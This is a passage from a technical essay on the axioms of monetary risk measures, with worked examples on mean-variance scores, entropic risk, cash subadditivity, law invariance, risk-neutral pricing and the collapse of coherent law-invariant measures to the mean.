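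Subtracting λ standard deviations from the mean can give a negative score to a payoff that never loses money, however small λ > 0 is. A ticket that pays 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise scores q − λ√(q(1 − q)), which is negative whenever 0 < q < λ²/(1 + λ²). With λ = 0.1, someone using this rule would reject a free ticket whose chance of winning is positive but below about 1%.

A monetary measure with ρ(0) = 0 must value every prospect at no less than its worst payoff, so the penalty cannot exceed the gap between the mean and that payoff. For the ticket, the gap is 1 and the standard deviation is 3, so the standard deviation is too large a penalty. Han and colleagues prove that this condition is also sufficient for deviation measures that scale with the position and do not penalise pooling. They work with losses, so their gap is between the largest loss and the mean. The average shortfall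 below the mean satisfies the condition. The ticket falls short of its mean by 1 with probability 0.9, so its score becomes 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.

### Mean minus variance

Many finance models subtract a multiple of the variance instead. Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues (2004), in *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences*, use the score E[X] − (θ/2)Var(X) and give an example with θ = 2 and four equally likely states:

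| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| g | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2.75 | 2.1875 | 0.5625 |

The extra unit in state 4 raises the mean by 0.25 and the variance by almost 1, so the better prospect gets the lower score.

The same thing can happen in a portfolio. In another of their examples, θ is 10, a safe asset returns nothing, and a risky asset has five possible returns. The best of these is 5%, with probability 10%. The optimal holding of the risky asset is 2.08 times the investor's wealth. If the best return rises to 200% and nothing else changes, the optimal holding falls to 0.057 times wealth.

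Maccheroni and colleagues show that the score is monotone among prospects that never pay more than 1/θ above their mean. For other prospects, they cap the payoffs at the highest level that makes the prospect meet this condition, then apply the usual formula. For both f and g the cap is 2.5, which turns each into (1, 2, 2.5, 2.5), with mean 2, variance 0.375 and score 1.625. The two prospects now tie, which monotonicity allows. *Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean–variance preferences* (2025) offers a natural interpretation of the cap, in which the investor may set aside part of the payoff and does so whenever the remainder scores higher. In the portfolio example, the capped rule reduces the holding only from 2.08 to 1.84, however large the best return becomes.

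### Expected utility and wealth

Expected utility E[u(X)] is law-invariant, and it is monotone if u is increasing. It is not translation-invariant, but that failure is partly one of units, since payoffs are in dollars and the value is in utility. The fairer test is the certainty equivalent

C(X) = u⁻¹(E[u(X)]),

the sure payoff with the same utility.

With the utility function u(x) = √x, for payoffs that are never negative, an even chance of 0 or 100 has expected utility 5 and a certainty equivalent of 25, so a sure 30 is better. Adding 100 to both options raises the gamble's expected utility to (10 + 14.14)/2 = 12.07 and its certainty equivalent to about 145.7, so the gamble is now better than the sure 130. The certainty equivalent has risen by about 120.7, more than the 100 added.

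An economist would probably not call this a fault. Someone with nothing else to live on has good reason to take the sure 30, and much less reason once 100 is guaranteed. Economists call this decreasing absolute risk aversion, and logarithmic utility has it too. Foster and Hart's risk index, one of those that Föllmer and Weber survey, is the wealth at which a person with logarithmic utility is indifferent to a bet. For an even chance of winning 120 or losing 100, it is 600, because 720 × 500 = 600². The person refuses the bet below that wealth and accepts it above, which is impossible under any translation-invariant measure.

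If a risk measure is a capital requirement, translation invariance follows from the definition, but as a claim about a person's preferences, translation invariance is much stronger and often false.

Expected utility can still produce a translation-invariant measure if we fix the starting wealth. In a construction that Föllmer and Weber describe, ρ(X) is the highest price at which someone with square-root utility and wealth 100 would buy X. For the even chance of 0 or 100, the price is 43.75, since paying it leaves 56.25 or 156.25, with an average utility of (7.5 + 12.5)/2 = 10, the same as √100. Adding a sure c to the prospect raises this price by exactly c. Wealth still matters through the choice of measure, since a starting wealth of 1,000 gives a different measure, under which the same gamble is worth about 49.4.

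Mean minus variance also comes from the optimal split between money now and money later that gave the second formula for CVaR. With the quadratic utility x − (θ/2)x², the best amount to take now is the mean, and the result is exactly E[X] − (θ/2)Var(X). Quadratic utility peaks at 1/θ and then declines, which is why raising a payoff that is already more than 1/θ above the mean lowers the value.

### Why only linear and exponential utility work

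Some utility functions do have translation-invariant certainty equivalents. Föllmer and Weber credit the classification to Bruno de Finetti in 1931, and Muliere and Parmigiani (1993), in *Utility and Means in the 1930s*, place it in a debate of that period about which averages deserve the name. If u is smooth and strictly increasing, the argument is short:

1. Fix c and define a shifted utility v(x) = u(x + c). The certainty equivalent of X under v is C(X + c) − c. Translation invariance makes this equal to C(X), so u and v give every prospect the same certainty equivalent.
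2. Two such utilities can differ only in scale and origin. To see this, set both to 0 at some low payoff and to 1 at some high one. The utility of any payoff x in between is then the chance of the high payoff that makes the gamble exactly as good as x, and this chance is the same for both. Hence u(x + c) = a(c)u(x) + b(c), with a(c) > 0.
3. Differentiate in x to get u′(x + c) = a(c)u′(x). Setting x = 0 gives a(c) = u′(c)/u′(0), so the function h(x) = u′(x)/u′(0) satisfies h(x + c) = h(x)h(c).
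4. The only continuous positive solutions are h(x) = exp(βx). If β = 0, u is linear. Otherwise u is exp(βx)/β, up to scale and origin.

Linear utility gives the expectation. Exponential utility gives the entropic risk measure,

ρ(X) = (1/β) log E[exp(βX)],

which is risk-averse for β below zero.

### The entropic risk measure

The 100-state prospect from earlier pays −50 with probability 4%, 0 with probability 6% and 10 with probability 90%. With β = −0.1,

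E[exp(−0.1X)] = 0.04e⁵ + 0.06 + 0.9e⁻¹ ≈ 5.94 + 0.06 + 0.33 = 6.33,

and the value is −10 log 6.33, or about −18.4. The four bad states contribute 94% of the sum. Other values of β give:

| β | → −∞ | −1 | −0.1 | −0.01 | → 0 | 0.1 | → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | −50 | −46.8 | −18.4 | 6.2 | 7 | 9.2 | 10 |

The limits are the essential infimum, the expectation and the essential supremum. The size of β depends on the currency unit because β multiplies a payoff, so a β of −0.1 for payoffs in dollars becomes −0.001 for payoffs in cents.

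Like other concave monetary measures, the risk-averse version is the minimum, over probability measures Q, of the expected payoff under Q plus a penalty. The penalty is 1/|β| times the relative entropy of Q with respect to P, which is the average of log(Q/P) under Q. For the 100-state prospect, the minimising Q raises the probability of −50 from 4% to 94%. The expected payoff under Q is −46.4 and the penalty is 27.9, so the sum is again about −18.4.

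The entropic measure is not coherent, because it does not scale with the position, although *Monotone Additive Statistics* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) describes it in passing as coherent. Doubling every payoff of the 100-state prospect lowers its value from −18.4 to −67.8, rather than to −36.8. It is debatable whether this counts against the measure, since a position twice as large may well be more than twice as dangerous.

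Petrik and Ghavamzadeh illustrate the measure with a car insurance example. A driver owns a car worth 10,000 dollars. A minor accident costs 2,500 dollars and has probability 7.5%, and a major one costs 10,000 dollars and has probability 0.5%.

| | Premium | Deductible | Expectation | Entropic, β = −0.0002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 0 | none | −237.5 | −388 |
| High deductible | 112 | 2,000 | −272 | −305 |
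| Low deductible | 322 | 100 | −330 | −330 |

The expectation ranks no insurance first, and the entropic measure ranks the high deductible first. Because the entropic measure is translation invariant, its ranking does not depend on the driver's savings. This is convenient for an analyst who cannot observe those savings, but it is less convincing as a description of how drivers behave.

### Adding independent risks

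If X and Y are independent, the entropic value of X + Y is the sum of their separate values, because the expectation of exp(βX)exp(βY) factorises. Translation invariance is the special case in which Y is constant. An independent background risk therefore never changes how the measure ranks two prospects. (The measure is also consistent over time when applied step by step.)

Mu and colleagues prove that entropic measures and their weighted averages over β are the only monotone, law-invariant measures of bounded payoffs that have this additivity and assign a sure payoff c the value c. They apply the result to a firm whose employees make independent decisions. Unless all employees use the same measure of this kind, the combined outcome of their choices may be stochastically dominated by that of another set of choices.

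Mean minus a multiple of the variance is also additive, because the variances of independent payoffs add up. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Two Moments for Risk-Monotone Additive Statistics*, gives it an axiomatic defence by replacing monotonicity with aversion to mean-preserving spreads, which scatter the payoffs more widely without changing their mean. On the set of all payoffs with finite variance, the only additive certainty equivalents are then those of the form E[X] − k Var(X) with k ≥ 0. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) had established this for payoffs whose moments are all finite.

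The proof starts with two bounded prospects that have the same mean but different variances. There is some independent noise that, when added to both, makes the higher-variance prospect a mean-preserving spread of the other. Aversion to such spreads then determines the ranking of the noisy prospects, and additivity preserves that ranking when the noise is removed. So only the mean and variance can matter, and additivity makes the dependence on variance linear.

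The entropic measure has both of Whitmeyer's properties on bounded payoffs, but it is excluded on the larger set because it equals minus infinity for some payoffs with thick lower tails. This is a respectable case for mean minus variance, though I would hesitate to call it decisive, since a critic could fairly point out that mean minus variance still ranks g below f.

The conflict disappears for normally distributed payoffs. The entropic value of a normal payoff is exactly its mean plus β/2 times its variance, and if one of two jointly normal payoffs is never less than the other, they differ only by a constant.

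### Cash subadditivity

A different objection to translation invariance concerns time. A bank sets aside its reserve today, but the payoff arrives later, and the axiom treats the two as the same kind of money. El Karoui and Ravanelli (2007), in *Cash Sub-additive Risk Measures and Interest Rate Ambiguity*, propose a weaker axiom. In the gains convention it reads

ρ(X + m) ≤ ρ(X) + m for every m ≥ 0,

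so a sure dollar later adds at most a dollar of value today.

Let D be the discount factor, between 0 and 1, and let ρ₀ be a monetary measure of discounted payoffs. If ρ(X) = ρ₀(DX), then ρ(X + m) = ρ₀(DX + Dm) ≤ ρ₀(DX + m) = ρ(X) + m. A change of units restores the original axiom when D is a known constant, but no single change of units restores it when D is uncertain.

Suppose a regulator knows only that D lies between 0.90 and 0.98, and assumes the worst. Gains are then multiplied by 0.90 and losses by 0.98. If ρ₀ is the expectation, an even chance of winning or losing 100 is worth (90 − 98)/2 = −4. Adding 100 to the payoff raises the value by 94, to 90, and adding another 100 raises it by only 90, to 180.

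Default can have a more drastic effect. El Karoui and Ravanelli also cover a measure of insolvency risk that counts only the expected discounted loss, so once a firm has enough cash to cover every loss, more cash does not lower the measured risk.

A current example is Lambda value at risk, in which the tail fraction depends on the size of the loss. Zou lists it as monotone, law-invariant and cash-subadditive, but not translation-invariant. Suppose the tail fraction is 1% for losses up to 100 and 5% for larger ones. A position that loses 90 with probability 4%, and otherwise pays 0, then has value −90. Subtracting a sure 20 turns the loss of 90 into a loss of 110. A 4% chance of losing more than 100 is within the 5% tail fraction, so the new value is −100. The value falls by 10, but translation invariance requires it to fall by 20.

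The weaker axiom, cash subadditivity, assumes that a future dollar never costs more than a dollar today, which negative interest rates contradict. *Beyond cash-additive risk measures* (2012) examines reserves held in a bond that may default. The axiom holds if only the interest is at risk, but it fails for a CVaR-based requirement when the probability of losing some of the invested capital exceeds the tail fraction. A dollar of reserves may then shrink before it is needed, so a sure future dollar can replace more than one dollar of reserves.

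### One failure at a time

Each rule below fails exactly one of the three original axioms, so no two of them imply the third.

| Rule | Monotone | Translation-invariant | Law-invariant | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean minus standard deviation | no | yes | yes | The free ticket scores −2, and no ticket scores 0 |
| Certainty equivalent of square-root utility | yes | no | yes | Adding 100 raises the gamble from 25 to 145.7 |
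| Expectation with heads at 60%, when P makes the coin fair | yes | yes | no | 10 on heads is worth 6, and 10 on tails is worth 4 |

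## A rule that counts one outcome of a coin toss twice

An expectation that gives heads 60% when the coin is fair breaks law invariance and neither of the other two axioms. Benyamine and colleagues illustrate the same failure with a slightly different rule. Their two equally likely states, ω₁ and ω₂, can stand for heads and tails, and the rule is

ρ(X) = X(heads) + E[X].

The rule adds the payoff on heads to the average of the two payoffs, which already includes it. This gives ρ(X) = 1.5 X(heads) + 0.5 X(tails), so a dollar on heads counts three times as much as a dollar on tails.

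In the earlier coin example, X pays 10 on heads and Y pays 10 on tails. They have the same law and a mean of 5, but the rule gives X a score of 10 + 5 = 15 and Y a score of 0 + 5 = 5.

Benyamine and colleagues call such measures less interpretable and difficult to work with, because they require tracking which realization of the uncertainty occurred instead of only its statistical properties. This slightly overstates the burden, because the score can be computed before the toss, without knowing how the coin will land. Computing it does require knowing which payoff goes with which state, whereas a law-invariant rule requires only the payoffs and their odds. The difference is trivial for one coin but not for a model with thousands of uncertain quantities. The example also gives no reason why heads should count for more.

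### A second flaw and its repair

The rule also breaks translation invariance. A sure payment of c scores c + c = 2c, and adding c to any prospect raises its score by 2c rather than c. The score of 15 therefore can't be a sensible price for X, which never pays more than 10.

Someone who treated the scores as prices would pay 2 dollars for a sure dollar. Philosophers call a set of bets that loses money in every state a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes a person whose degrees of belief in a statement and its negation are both 0.51. This person pays 1.02 dollars for two bets that together return exactly 1 dollar, a loss of 2 cents. The weights in the coin rule sum to 2, so the corresponding loss is 1 dollar.

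Halving the rule repairs this:

½ρ(X) = ¾ X(heads) + ¼ X(tails).

The halved rule is the expected payoff under a probability measure Q that gives heads probability 3/4. Like any expectation under a single measure, it is coherent. It values X at 7.5 and Y at 2.5, and it ranks all prospects as the original does. The halved value is the original rule's certainty equivalent, because the sure sum c that scores the same as X satisfies 2c = ρ(X). The original rule's preferences were compatible with translation invariance, and only its units were wrong. Halving corrects the units, so the halved rule breaks only law invariance.

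### What the halved rule chooses

| Prospect | Heads | Tails | Mean for a fair coin | Value under the halved rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Y | 0 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| X, after paying 5 for it | 5 | −5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 8 on heads | 8 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

Someone who holds Y and follows the rule will pay up to 5 to swap it for X. If the coin is fair, they will be paying for a swap that doesn't change their odds.

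The rule also ranks 8 on heads above 10 on tails, with values of 6 and 2.5. Under P, the second prospect stochastically dominates the first, because each pays nothing half the time, and otherwise the second pays 10 and the first pays 8. The ranking doesn't violate monotonicity, because the first prospect pays more if the coin lands heads.

On heads, this choice leaves the person 8 better off than the other choice would, and on tails 10 worse off. With a fair coin, that is an average loss of 1 per toss, which is hard to see from a single toss. Over 100 tosses the average loss is 100, with a standard deviation of 90. The person comes out ahead if at least 56 tosses land heads, which happens about 14% of the time. Over 1,000 tosses the average loss is 1,000, the standard deviation is about 285, and the chance of coming out ahead is roughly 0.02%.

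The rule can make even worse choices, because it prefers any payoff above 3.33 on heads to 10 on tails. The average cost can therefore be nearly 3.33 per toss, two thirds of what the rejected bet is worth.

All of these costs are for a fair coin. If heads has probability 3/4, choosing 8 on heads gains 3.5 per toss on average.

### Mistake, belief or need

If the person accepts that the coin is fair and has the same use for money whichever way it lands, the weight of 3/4 is a mistake. If the person sincerely thinks the coin favours heads, a record of tosses can correct that belief fairly quickly. Ten heads in 20 tosses are about 18 times as likely with a fair coin as with one that lands heads 75% of the time, and 50 heads in 100 tosses are about 1.8 million times as likely.

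The Principal Principle is the philosophical norm that a person should defer to known chances. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) presents a Dutch book argument for it, separate from the older argument that degrees of belief should obey the probability axioms. However, the coin bets don't produce a certain loss. A person who pays 5 to swap Y for X is 5 better off on heads and 15 worse off on tails, so the objection is that the person loses on average.

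A second possibility is that the person has a different belief about the coin and may be right. Perhaps the analyst assumed a fair coin for convenience, while the person watched someone bend it. X and Y then have the same odds only in the analyst's model. The person believes X has a 75% chance of paying 10 and Y has a 25% chance, which is enough to explain why they prefer X. The two disagree about a fact, and more tosses would settle it.

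The third reading leaves the coin fair and makes money more valuable on heads. Suppose the toss decides whether the person loses a job, with heads meaning that the job is gone, and suppose a dollar is then worth three times as much. The average worth of a prospect is

½ · 3 · X(heads) + ½ · 1 · X(tails),

which is exactly the original rule before halving. Taking 8 on heads over 10 on tails is now ordinary insurance. The average cost of 1 per toss is the premium, and there is nothing irrational about paying it. (Market prices also give extra weight to payoffs in states where money is scarce.) This defence does need some connection between the coin and the person's circumstances. An isolated coin toss doesn't change what a dollar is worth to anyone.

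No set of choices between these bets can separate the readings. The choices depend only on the probability of each state multiplied by the value of a dollar there, and many combinations give the same 3-to-1 weights:

| Probability of heads | Value of a dollar on heads, relative to tails |
|---|---|
| 9/10 | 1/3 |
| 3/4 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 3 |
| 1/4 | 9 |

*Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) shows in general that, with two states, any probability strictly between 0 and 1 can represent the same preferences if utility may depend on the state. The second row of the table looks natural because it gives a dollar the same value in both states. A person's choices can show that such a representation exists, but not that it describes what the person believes.

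The same difficulty arises in insurance, legal judgments and medical decisions. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) gives the example of a patient's wife, whose bets on his recovery do not reveal how likely she thinks it is, because she may value money differently if he doesn't recover. Researchers disagree about how serious the difficulty is. In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) reports the prevailing view that the problem can be solved only when the decision maker can influence which state occurs, and argues against it.

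### Why nobody can pump the rule

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the victim, that leaves the victim poorer in every state. The halved rule is safe from money pumps, even though a person who follows it will pay 5 for a change of label.

Let T₁, …, Tₙ be the changes that n accepted trades make to the person's payoff, with prices included. The rule is linear, so it accepts a trade only if E_Q[Tᵢ] ≥ 0, whatever the person already holds. Summing over the trades gives E_Q[T₁ + … + Tₙ] ≥ 0. If the total were negative in both states, its expectation under Q would be negative, so the person avoids a loss in at least one state.

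In the swap example, a dealer can charge 5 for replacing Y with X. The person demands at least 5 to take Y back. The dealer can therefore collect the payment once, but can't gain more by reversing the swap and repeating it.

The Dutch book theorem and its converse concern the same kind of safety. They require betting weights to be probabilities but not to match the coin's chances, so 3/4 and 1/4 qualify just as well as 1/2 and 1/2.

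This protection covers one rule used consistently, and it fails if two people who share funds use different weights. Suppose one desk at a firm uses the halved rule and values X at 7.5, while another uses the fair-coin expectation and values X at 5. An outsider sells X to the first desk for 7 and buys X from the second for 6. Each desk thinks it got a good price, but the two bets cancel and the firm loses 1 however the coin lands.

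### Law invariance under which probability?

The halved rule is an expectation under Q, so it depends only on a prospect's law under Q. A person who believes in Q would call it law-invariant and say that the fair-coin analyst breaks the axiom.

With only two states, the first half of that claim is trivially true because the states have unequal probabilities under Q, as with the earlier bent coin, so every rule is law-invariant. Liebrich and Wang (2026), in *Eliciting reference measures of law-invariant functionals*, make this point with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 and a rule that depends only on the value in the less likely state.

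Bonalli, Bonnet-Weill and Pfeiffer (2025), in *A Characterization of Law-Invariant and Coherent Risk Measures through Optimal Transport*, use the same probabilities with a rule that depends only on the outcome in the more likely state. They point out that the value this rule gives an uncertain prospect can be higher than the prospect's average.

To give the claim some content, draw a uniform random number along with the toss, as before. Many different prospects now share a law under Q, and the halved rule, extended as the expectation under Q, really does treat them alike. It also can't be law-invariant under any other atomless measure P′:

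1. Divide the states into N events that are equally likely under P′. A bet of 1 on any of them has the same law, so law invariance gives all N bets the same value.
2. Together the bets pay 1 for certain. The rule is linear and values a sure 1 at 1, so each bet is worth 1/N.
3. The value of such a bet is the probability of its event under Q. So Q agrees with P′ on every event in the division, and on every union of them.
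4. Since N can be as large as we like, such unions approximate any event from inside and outside. Hence Q = P′.

The same four steps show that a linear monetary rule that is law-invariant under the fair coin P must be the expectation under P, which values both X and Y at 5. *Do law-invariant linear functionals collapse to the mean?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2021) shows that, on a wide range of spaces of unbounded prospects, a law-invariant linear functional must be a scalar multiple of the expectation. The paper also constructs a space on which this result fails.

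A condition much weaker than full linearity is enough to make a rule the expectation. Liebrich (2026), in *A unifying perspective on the collapse to the mean for law-invariant functionals*, reviews results for translation-invariant rules that are consistent with the preferences shared by all risk-averse expected-utility maximisers. Under a continuity condition, if ρ(tZ) = tρ(Z) for just one uncertain prospect Z and every t, positive or negative, then ρ is the expectation. Since a negative t means selling the prospect, a coherent law-invariant rule other than the expectation must have different buying and selling prices for every uncertain prospect. For instance, under CVaR at a tail fraction of 50%, the buying price of X is 0 and the price for taking on the obligation to pay X is 10. Under the halved rule, both prices are 7.5.

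We can instead give up linearity and repair the rule like the 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 rule, by giving the worse payoff a weight of 3/4 whether it comes on heads or tails. Both bets are then worth 2.5, and their sum, a sure 10, is worth 10. The repaired rule can represent caution, but not a belief that heads is likelier or a special need for money on heads.

### Recovering the probability from the values

If law invariance is relative to a probability measure, one can ask which measure a given rule uses. Liebrich and Wang imagine a regulator who prescribes CVaR but doesn't know a bank's internal probability model, or doubts that the bank has disclosed it truthfully. The regulator sees only the values the bank reports.

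For CVaR the model can be read off from small events. A prospect that loses 1 if an event A occurs, and otherwise pays 0, has a CVaR of −P(A)/p as long as P(A) is at most p. For a likelier event the value is stuck at −1. Take a tail fraction of 5% and an event to which the bank secretly assigns 12%, and split the event into equal pieces:

| Pieces | Probability of each | CVaR of losing 1 on each piece | Total, sign reversed |
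|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6% | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | 4% | −0.8 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 3% | −0.6 | 2.4 |

The total stops rising once every piece is small enough. The same procedure applied to the whole state space gives 20, which is 1/p, so the regulator also learns the tail fraction p. The event's probability is therefore 2.4/20 = 12%.

The general method uses the measures in a rule's dual representation. For CVaR, each of these measures gives an event at most 1/p times its probability under P, and the smallest measure that lies above all of them is P/p. Liebrich and Wang prove that for any law-invariant rule, if P is atomless and such a smallest bound exists, the bound is a multiple of P. When a rule is law-invariant, rearranging the density of one of these measures across equally likely states gives another measure in the set. The smallest bound that covers every rearrangement must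 therefore have a constant density with respect to P.

An observer who doesn't know whether a rule is law-invariant can still use the method. If the bound is neither zero nor a multiple of an atomless probability measure, the rule is not law-invariant. If the bound is a nonzero multiple of such a measure, the rule can be law-invariant only under that measure. The observer can test this by looking for two prospects that have the same law under the measure but to which the rule assigns different values.

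For the halved coin rule with the added random number, the set contains only Q, so the method returns a probability of 3/4 for heads. It would return the same answer for someone who knows that the coin is fair but needs money three times as badly on heads. The recovered measure describes the weight the rule gives each state, and I would hesitate to call it a belief.

P is even easier to recover from the entropic measure. As the stake t approaches zero, ρ(tX)/t approaches E[X] for every β, so we can read the probabilities directly from the values of very small bets.

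At a tail fraction of 5%, the VaR of losing 1 on an event is −1 if the event's probability is above 5%, and 0 otherwise. This makes VaR harder to handle, because small pieces of an event all have value 0 and adding those values gives no information about its probability. Liebrich and Wang get round this by repeatedly halving the threshold. An event A has a probability above 2.5% exactly when there is an event B, no likelier than A, such that A and B together have a probability above 5%. VaR can also be used to check that B is no likelier than A. This holds if every event C outside A that brings the probability above 5% when combined with B also does so when combined with A. Repeating the test gives thresholds of 1.25%, 0.625% and so on, until the pieces are fine enough to measure any event.

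A regulator could not simply run this procedure, because it requires values for arbitrarily small events and, for VaR, a search over all events at every step. Liebrich and Wang describe their results as purely theoretical and offer no algorithm.

Some rules have more than one reference measure. The essential infimum uses P only to determine which events have probability zero, so it is law-invariant under the fair coin, Q, and every other measure with the same zero-probability events. Liebrich (2022), in *Are reference measures of law-invariant functionals unique?*, proves that a monotone rule for bounded prospects has at most one atomless reference measure, unless the rule depends only on the worst and best payoffs.

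## Prices of assets that pay in good times or bad

Assets that pay the same amounts with the same probabilities often have different market prices. Suppose that next year brings either a recession or a boom, each with probability 1/2, and that the interest rate is zero. An asset that pays 100 only in a recession costs 60, and one that pays 100 only in a boom costs 40. Together they cost 100 and pay a certain 100, consistent with the zero interest rate.

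| | Recession | Boom | Mean | Price | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recession asset | 100 | 0 | 50 | 60 | −17% |
| Boom asset | 0 | 100 | 50 | 40 | 25% |
| Both together | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| A share | 80 | 130 | 105 | 100 | 5% |

The share pays the same as 0.8 recession assets and 1.3 boom assets, so its price follows from theirs. In general, a payoff X costs 0.6 X(recession) + 0.4 X(boom). Like the halved coin rule, this pricing rule is an expectation under a probability measure Q that differs from P, so it is monotone and translation-invariant but not law-invariant.

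Financial economists call Q the risk-neutral probability and P the physical one. By a standard theorem, given suitable conditions, prices in a market without trading costs or riskless profits are expectations under some such Q. Bellini, Koch-Medina and colleagues (2021), in *Law-invariant functionals that collapse to the mean*, note that these prices are law-invariant under P only if Q and P are the same, which requires every asset to have the same expected return.

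### Why recession money costs more

Suppose everyone has logarithmic utility and an income of 80 in a recession and 120 in a boom. If both assets cost 50, everyone would try to sell the boom asset and buy the recession asset until they had 100 in each state. But there is only 80 per person in a recession, so they can't all do this, and their demand pushes up the price of the recession asset.

At prices of 60 and 40, each person's income is worth 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 120 = 96. With logarithmic utility and equal odds, each person does best by spending half of this on each state. That buys 48/0.6 = 80 in a recession and 48/0.4 = 120 in a boom, which is what people already have, so nobody wants to trade and the market clears.

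Buyers value an extra dollar 1.5 times as much when their income is 80 as when it is 120, so they can reasonably pay 60 for the recession asset even if they don't think a recession is the more likely outcome.

Their preferences over total income are law-invariant, because expected utility depends only on the law. The certainty equivalent of an income under logarithmic utility is the geometric mean, here √(80 × 120) ≈ 98.0. An extra 10 in a recession raises it to √(90 × 120) ≈ 103.9, while an extra 10 in a boom raises it to only √(80 × 130) ≈ 102.0. The two bonuses have the same law, but they produce total incomes with different laws. Law-invariant preferences over total wealth thus lead to state-dependent prices for its parts. Liebrich cites a related result that anyone with law-invariant preferences who is always indifferent between full insurance and any other contract with the same law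 must be risk-neutral.

In the earlier defence of the coin rule, the toss decided whether one person lost a job. A recession hits everybody, so people cannot remove the risk by pooling it. Pooling does remove most of the risk of house fires when they are independent. If 10,000 houses each have an independent 1% chance of a fire costing 100,000, the average claim per house has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of only about 100, so a competitive insurer can charge little more than the mean. Law invariance therefore suits fire insurance much better than insurance against recessions.

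A dealer who ignored this and traded both assets at 50 would lose money to anyone who noticed. A customer could buy the recession asset from the dealer for 50, sell it in the market for 60 and keep 10 whatever happened to the economy.

Investors who have no other income and care only about the law of their payoff can also take advantage of the market's prices by choosing the boom asset, which gives them an even chance of 100 for 40 instead of 60. In general, they want their large payoffs in the cheap states. Liebrich and Munari (2022) warn in *Law-Invariant Functionals that Collapse to the Mean* that this rule holds only if the set of allowed payoffs satisfies a monotonicity condition, which some papers omit. For example, an investor who must spend exactly 60 and receive exactly an even chance of 100 or nothing has to buy the recession asset.

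### Law invariance as an axiom of insurance pricing

Wang, Young and Panjer (1997), in *Axiomatic characterization of insurance prices*, proposed four axioms for insurance prices in a competitive market. One was law invariance under the physical probability. The axioms imply that the price of covering a nonnegative loss L has the form

π(L) = ∫₀^∞ g(P(L > x)) dx,

where g is an increasing function with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1. This is a Choquet integral, an average computed with distorted probabilities. If g(s) = s, the price is the expected loss, and a larger g adds a safety margin. With g(0.01) = 0.015, covering the fire risk above costs 1,500 instead of 1,000.

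When these rules are expressed in terms of gains, they are quantile averages, and they are coherent when g is concave. In the two-state market only g(1/2) matters. If it is 0.6, the insurer charges 60 to sell either asset and pays only 40 to buy either one, because it gives a weight of 0.6 to whichever outcome is worse for it. The bid–ask spread is therefore 20.

At the end of their paper, Wang, Young and Panjer suggested that rules of this kind could also price financial derivatives, and Wang developed the idea in 2000 and 2002. In the two-state market, the insurer's buying price, 0.6 times the worse payoff plus 0.4 times the better one, equals the market price of every asset that pays at least as much in a boom as in a recession. The selling price equals the market price of every asset that pays at least as much in a recession as in a boom. Choosing between the two prices therefore requires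 knowing in which state the asset pays more, and the law of the payoff does not contain that information.

The Black–Scholes model of option prices has a similar structure. All payoffs depend on a single stock price, and a call option pays more the higher that price ends up, so ranking its payoffs also ranks the states. *On some claims related to Choquet integral risk measures* (2012) concludes that Wang's claim to a universal pricing method is reasonable only in the Black–Scholes framework and unconvincing in more realistic models such as Lévy processes, where prices can jump.

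Castagnoli, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2004) raised a more basic objection in *Choquet insurance pricing*. They call an asset frictionless if its buying and selling prices are equal. If prices are Choquet integrals that depend only on the payoff's law under an atomless P, one frictionless risky asset makes the whole market frictionless. Without law invariance, this still happens if the asset is "fully revealing", meaning that its payoff identifies the state.

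Suppose the boom asset trades at 40 with no spread. By law invariance, the recession asset must also trade at 40 with no spread. A coherent rule adds the prices of frictionless assets, so the pair costs 80. But the pair pays a sure 100, which must cost 100 under translation invariance. The only common price that avoids this contradiction is 50.

### The collapse to the mean

This is an instance of the "collapse to the mean", which we met earlier with the coin rule. By this result, a coherent law-invariant measure that is linear along one non-constant prospect Z must be the expectation. For a coherent measure, linearity along Z only requires that ρ(−Z) = −ρ(Z), meaning that Z has no bid–ask spread.

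Take N equally likely states, and let Z pay z₁, …, z_N, with zᵢ ≠ zⱼ for some pair of states i and j.

1. By the dual representation, ρ(X) is the lowest expected payoff of X over a set 𝒬 of probability measures. So ρ(Z) is the lowest value of E_Q[Z], and −ρ(−Z) is the highest. Linearity makes them equal, and every Q in 𝒬 therefore gives Z the same expected payoff.
2. As in the proof of Kusuoka's theorem, we can add every rearrangement of every Q to 𝒬 without changing ρ. Permuting the states then leaves 𝒬 unchanged.
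3. Take any Q in 𝒬 with probabilities q₁, …, q_N, and swap qᵢ with qⱼ to get Q′. Since Q′ is also in 𝒬, step 1 gives

 0 = E_Q[Z] − E_Q′[Z] = (qᵢ − qⱼ)(zᵢ − zⱼ).

The second factor is not zero, so qᵢ = qⱼ.
4. For any two entries of Q, some rearrangement of Q puts them in positions i and j. This rearrangement also belongs to 𝒬, so the two entries are equal by step 3. So every entry is 1/N, 𝒬 contains only P, and ρ is the expectation.

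For the insurer's rule, 𝒬 contains both (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). The recession asset is worth 60 under the first and 40 under the second, which explains the spread of 20.

A very small spread does not help much. If a rule gives weight w to the worse payoff and 1 − w to the better one, the spread on either asset is 100(2w − 1). A spread of 1 requires w = 0.505, and the rule's selling price for the recession asset is then 50.5, still far below the market's 60.

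Suppose a position is acceptable if its value is at least zero. Bellini and colleagues also conclude that a nonzero position and its exact opposite can't both be acceptable under a coherent law-invariant measure that satisfies a mild continuity condition and isn't the expectation. The two positions cancel when combined, so their values can't add up to more than zero. If both were acceptable, both values would therefore be zero. The position would then have no spread, and the measure would collapse to the expectation.

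### Cash and risky assets

The counterpart of translation invariance for a risky asset Z is

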